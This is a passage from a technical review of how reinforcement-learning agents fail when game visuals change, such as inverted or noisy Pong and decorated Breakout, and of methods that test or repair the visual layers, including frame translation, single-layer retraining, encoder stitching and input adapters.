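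Transfer between entirely different games is even less predictable. *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?* (2020) ran 111 experiments with Berzerk, Krull and River Raid, and found that the benefit varied widely and often depended on the direction of transfer. Fine-tuning the old layers was generally better than freezing them, whereas freezing was better on unchanged Catch. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022) found little difference between keeping the whole old network and keeping only its convolutional layers, probably because Atari games have too little in common. Freezing makes sense when the old features suit the new picture, which they don't in inverted Pong.

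### A change of colour halfway through training

An agent with a different design can adapt to a changed appearance much faster. *AXIOM* (2025) presents an agent that has no neural network. The agent groups the pixels of each frame into objects and describes each object by its position, colour and shape. A separate part of the model uses colour and shape to assign each object to a type, and the agent learns how each type moves and what happens when objects meet.

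The researchers tested it on ten simple games they had made, with 10,000 steps of training per game. In one set of tests, they changed the colour or shape of every object at step 5,000 and let the agent go on learning. New shapes did little harm because the agent still recognised the object types. After a colour change, it treated the objects as new types and had to relearn how they behave. Its performance dipped slightly but recovered within the remaining 5,000 steps, whereas the Pong and Breakout agents needed millions of frames.

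The comparison somewhat favours AXIOM, since its games use plain single-colour shapes that suit its way of dividing up a picture. The colour test also shows that a list of objects isn't enough by itself to carry knowledge over. The agent could still find every object and had only lost the ability to identify which was which. It could use what it had learned before the change when the researchers set it to identify objects by shape alone and match them to the old types, but they had to specify that colour no longer mattered.

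## Whether the fault lies only in the early layers

One way to locate the fault is to change one part of a failing agent and hold the rest fixed. If repairing only the picture or the first layers makes the agent play well again, its later layers must still work. Hsu and colleagues came close to this test in inverted Pong when they joined a new adversarial visual encoder to a DQN's frozen value layers. Other experiments separate the parts more cleanly, but they use other games or other kinds of network.

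### What a successful repair proves

Write the agent again as $a=g(d(x))$, where $d$ detects the objects and $g$ picks the move. Let $x'$ be the altered version of frame $x$, and $r$ a repair that gives the detector back what it would have seen:

$$d(r(x'))=d(x)\quad\Rightarrow\quad g(d(r(x')))=g(d(x))$$

The repaired agent makes the same moves as it would on clean frames, including the bad moves. The DQN that scored 19 on ordinary Pong and −15 against an opponent that stands still would get the same two scores on inverted frames if its first layer were corrected for inversion.

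A successful repair therefore can't show that an agent learned to follow the ball. It does show that a shortcut alone can't explain the failure on altered frames, because the repaired agent wins again with the shortcut still in place. But it can't show whether the failure comes from filters that can't handle altered frames or from uniform training images, since the uniform images may have produced those filters.

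The size of the repair also matters, because a large network that redraws the whole picture can compensate for almost any fault, while a change to one layer can succeed only if the fault is simple or close to that layer.

### Translating the picture back

In their Breakout experiment, Gamrian and Goldberg froze all of the agent's weights and changed only the picture. When they translated the decorated frames back to the original look, the agent regained roughly its original score.

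The translator learned without matching pairs of frames. One network, $G_1$, turns altered frames into original-looking ones, and another, $G_2$, does the reverse. Training requires $G_2(G_1(x'))$ to be close to $x'$, which discourages $G_1$ from producing a plausible but unrelated picture. The example frames came from untrained agents, so they included no skilled play.

Its pictures sometimes lacked the ball and often had extra, missing or smudged bricks. The agent coped with these errors but not with one extra rectangle the size of a brick. This is probably because bricks disappear in normal play, so the agent had seen gaps in the wall during training but not a brick-sized object in the empty space below. This fits the view that the agent tolerates only the variation it met in training.

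A failed repair is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the failure may come from the translator. On the version with the extra rectangle, the same agent scored up to 399 points with the translation method used in the main experiment and 26 with CycleGAN, another well-known method.

Errors in translated frames can lower an agent's score, as happened in the driving game Road Fighter. An agent trained on level 1 scored over 10,000 there and 0 on the other three levels. With translated frames, it scored 5,350 on levels 2 and 3 and 2,050 on level 4. It drove fast, stayed on the road and recovered from collisions, as it had learned to do on level 1. But the translator drew bonus cars in the same red as ordinary traffic, so the agent avoided them and missed 1,000 points each time. The translator also left out some cars, and the agent crashed into them. The later levels also have narrower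 roads and sharper turns, so better translation alone might not have restored the full score.

These results favour a fault on the visual side, since the frozen agents had kept their ability to play. They may not fully apply to a DQN, however. The Breakout agent had a recurrent layer, which carries information from one frame to the next and may have helped when the ball was missing, whereas a DQN has only its four stacked images. For noisy Pong, a translator would also have to remove the noise while keeping a ball of about two pixels, which is harder than removing a stationary rectangle.

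### Retraining one part at a time

Retraining a single part of the network is a smaller intervention. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues retrained one block of layers in trained image classifiers, using a few hundred to a few thousand new examples, and froze the rest. The best block to retrain depended on how the new data differed from the original training data. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

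| Change | No retraining | All layers retrained | Best single part retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted pictures, 14 kinds including Gaussian noise | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 (first block) |
| Labels in reverse order | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 (last layer) |
| Background no longer predicts the kind of bird | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 (last layer) |

The bird task contains a shortcut much like the opponent's paddle in Pong. In training, 95% of waterbirds appeared against water, so the classifier could rely on the background. Retraining the last layer was enough to correct this, which suggests that the network already had usable features for the bird but gave them too little weight. Corrupted pictures, by contrast, called for retraining the early layers.

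Lee and colleagues also prove a result that covers inverted colours. Take a network with two layers, $f(x)=v^\top\phi(Bx)$, where $\phi$ is the ReLU, and suppose the altered picture is $x'=Ax$ for some invertible matrix $A$. Replacing $B$ with $BA^{-1}$ restores the original output, because

$$BA^{-1}x'=BA^{-1}Ax=Bx$$

Inversion has this form once the list of pixels includes a constant 1 for the bias, and the exact correction of the DQN's first layer is a special case. Retraining only the last layer may not work. For example, the toy spot filter outputs zero everywhere on an inverted frame, so no later layer can recover the ball from its output. The theorem doesn't cover fresh noise, because fresh noise is not a fixed function of the clean picture.

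To test whether a layer was at fault if retraining it restores performance, the researchers damaged a known part of a classifier by adding random numbers to its weights, then retrained each part in turn. These are the resulting accuracies in per cent.

| Part retrained | First block damaged | Second block damaged | Third block damaged | Last layer damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
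| Second block | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
| Third block | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |
| All | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

Retraining the third block repaired a damaged last layer as well as retraining the last layer itself did, so recovery after retraining a part doesn't always mean that part was broken. But retraining the first block fixed damage to that block and almost nothing else. If retraining only the first layer of a DQN restored its play on noisy frames, that would be good evidence of a fault there.

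A classifier learns from correct labels, but a DQN has to learn from rewards and its own value estimates, which could make freezing the later layers more important. When Lee and colleagues adapted a classifier to corrupted photographs using only its own predictions, updating all layers cut its accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, whereas updating only the first block raised it to 49.0%. With correct labels, however, the advantage of retraining only one block shrank as the number of examples grew. An Atari agent can collect millions of frames, so the advantage may also be small for a DQN.

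Reinforcement learning also makes a failed retraining run hard to interpret. Tyo and Lipton showed this in *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?* with Rainbow, a successor of the DQN. They kept the first two or four of a trained agent's five layers, gave the others new random weights, and trained again with the kept layers either frozen or free to change. In the most informative runs, they retrained the agent on the same game, unaltered.

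With four layers kept and frozen, only the output layer had to learn. In Krull, the agent learned faster than a new network and ended with a higher score. In Berzerk, it gained nothing from starting with good visual features. In River Raid, it never learned a useful strategy, even though the original agent's output layer would have worked perfectly with those features. Training the kept layers as well did less harm, but in River Raid a new network still learned faster and reached a higher score.

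So an agent can fail to relearn a game even when its frozen layers are adequate. In the Breakout study, Gamrian and Goldberg also froze the first three convolutional layers and retrained the rest on decorated frames. Those agents failed, but so did agents whose layers were all free to change, and neither failure shows where the fault was. Tyo and Lipton tested no visual shift and ran each setting only three times, so their results don't support any of the three views over the others. The results still mean that the proposed Pong test, which freezes the first layer and retrains everything above it, would be conclusive only if the agent recovered.

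### Joining one agent's encoder to another's controller

Joining parts of two trained agents avoids this difficulty because it requires no further training. In *R3L*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on Pong with a plain, green or red background. They split each network after its convolutional layers, then connected one agent's encoder (the convolutional layers) to another's controller (the remaining layers).

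Joining ordinary agents directly gave scores of −20 or −21. This happened even when both agents had trained on the same background, so the failure isn't evidence about the effect of colour. Two networks that start from different random weights learn different internal codes, and one network's controller can't use the other's.

R3L gives all the agents a common code. It describes each frame by its similarity to a fixed set of reference frames, the anchors, which exist in every colour version. If $\phi(x)$ is the encoder's output for frame $x$ and $\phi(a_i)$ its output for anchor $i$, the controller receives

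$$z_i=\frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(a_i)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(a_i)\rVert}$$

Two encoders whose outputs differ only by a rotation produce the same $z_i$. The controllers have to train on $z_i$ from the start, so the method can't fix an existing DQN.

Intact R3L agents scored 20 or 21. Joined agents averaged between −7 and 8, depending on the pair of backgrounds. The three pairings with matching backgrounds averaged −0.3, and the six with different backgrounds averaged 1.7. Joining therefore lowered the scores, but a change of background didn't lower them further. The controllers evidently didn't need the background they had trained with, as long as the encoder suited the new one. This is the best evidence from Pong that a change of appearance can leave the later layers usable.

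Most of the results behind these averages must have been close to a total win or a total loss, because the reported standard deviations were 17 to 20. For scores between −21 and 21 with a mean of 0, the standard deviation can't exceed 21, and it reaches 21 only if half the results are total wins and half are total losses. Ricciardi and colleagues suggest that Atari games demand such precision that small errors in the encoder's output can lose the game. In CarRacing, a driving game where a car can correct a mistake, joined agents scored 776 to 810 across three background colours, close to the 797 to 832 of intact agents.

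A follow-up by the same group works with ordinary agents. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, fitted a map between the two codes,

$$\tau(h)=Rh+b$$

where $h$ is the output of one agent's encoder, and $R$ and $b$ come from matched pairs of frames. Both agents stay frozen. In CarRacing, the map raised the scores for mismatched and matched colours alike from between −4 and 175 to between 786 and 859, about as good as intact agents. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, joined agents scored only 8 to 52, compared with 192 and 221 for intact ones on the same task.

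After mapping, the encoders' outputs matched closely in both games, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.92. This was evidently not enough for a safe landing. A high average could be just as misleading in Pong, because the ball and paddles cover so little of the picture that a map could fit the background well and still misplace the ball.

For inverted Pong, the matched pairs would be easy to make by subtracting each frame's pixel values from 1. However, the method needs an encoder that has already learned the altered game, so it can show whether the old controller still works, but not whether the old filters could have been made to work.

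### An adapter in front of a frozen controller

An adapter repairs the picture before it reaches the agent, and some adapters also work on changes they never trained on. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents an adapter called ACO-MoE. For each frame, it selects one of nine repair networks to restore the colours and predict a mask of the important objects. It then blacks out everything outside the mask, much like the object masks that helped Pong agents.

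The adapter trained on pairs of clean and damaged pictures, with seven kinds of damage such as rain, blur and noise, and on pictures with new colours or video backgrounds. The controller was DreamerV3, an agent that learns to predict what will happen next. It trained only on clean scenes and averaged 769 points on eight tasks of moving simulated bodies and objects. When the seven kinds of damage alternated during a task, its average fell to 562, and the adapter raised it to 730.

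With both the adapter and the controller frozen, the researchers then tested six kinds of damage that neither had seen:

| Unseen change | Average return with adapter | Share of clean return |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 535.8 | 70% |
| Covered patch | 646.4 | 84% |
| Changed colour saturation | 738.1 | 96% |
| Shadow | 743.1 | 97% |
| Frost | 743.5 | 97% |
| Shot noise | 744.2 | 97% |

These figures don't show how much the adapter contributed to the pair's performance, since Fang and colleagues give no scores for the controller alone on these six changes. Shot noise also resembles the Gaussian noise in the adapter's training, so it is not a very demanding test of unfamiliar damage. Although the adapter was trained on motion blur, it raised the average there only from 557 to 569, probably because blur had removed detail that no repair could recover.

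In the simulated tests, the controller had trained on pictures with a black background, so an unrepaired frame had an unfamiliar background as well as the damage. Part of the fall from 769 to 562 may therefore be due to the background rather than to rain or noise. The same mismatch makes the comparison with ordinary image-restoration networks less fair, because those networks returned full scenes, which this controller had never learned to use. On a slightly different set of tasks, the best of them scored 546.6 and ACO-MoE scored 759.9.

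The robot experiments avoid this problem because the adapter repaired whole camera images and the frozen controller had trained on whole images. With motion blur, the robot arm succeeded in placing a cube or a cup in 3 of 40 attempts without the adapter and 35 of 40 with it. In a dark room with added noise, the adapter raised successes from 0 to 33 out of 40. Performance on clean images was perfect with and without the adapter.

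These results suggest that the fault is in the visual part. They also refine the view that training images are too uniform, since only the adapter, and not the controller, needed varied pictures. Varied training may therefore help a Pong agent mainly by improving the layers that process the screen image, in which case its value layers wouldn't need retraining on every kind of alteration.

But noise does less damage in these tasks than in Pong. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 12.5, on pixel values from 0 to 255, the simulated controller kept 592 of its 769 points even without an adapter, while the Pong DQN lost about four rallies in five at σ = 15. The bodies in the simulated tasks cover many pixels, so light noise hides less of them, and DreamerV3 has a memory that can compensate for a noisy frame. Restoring performance with an adapter would therefore be harder in Pong.
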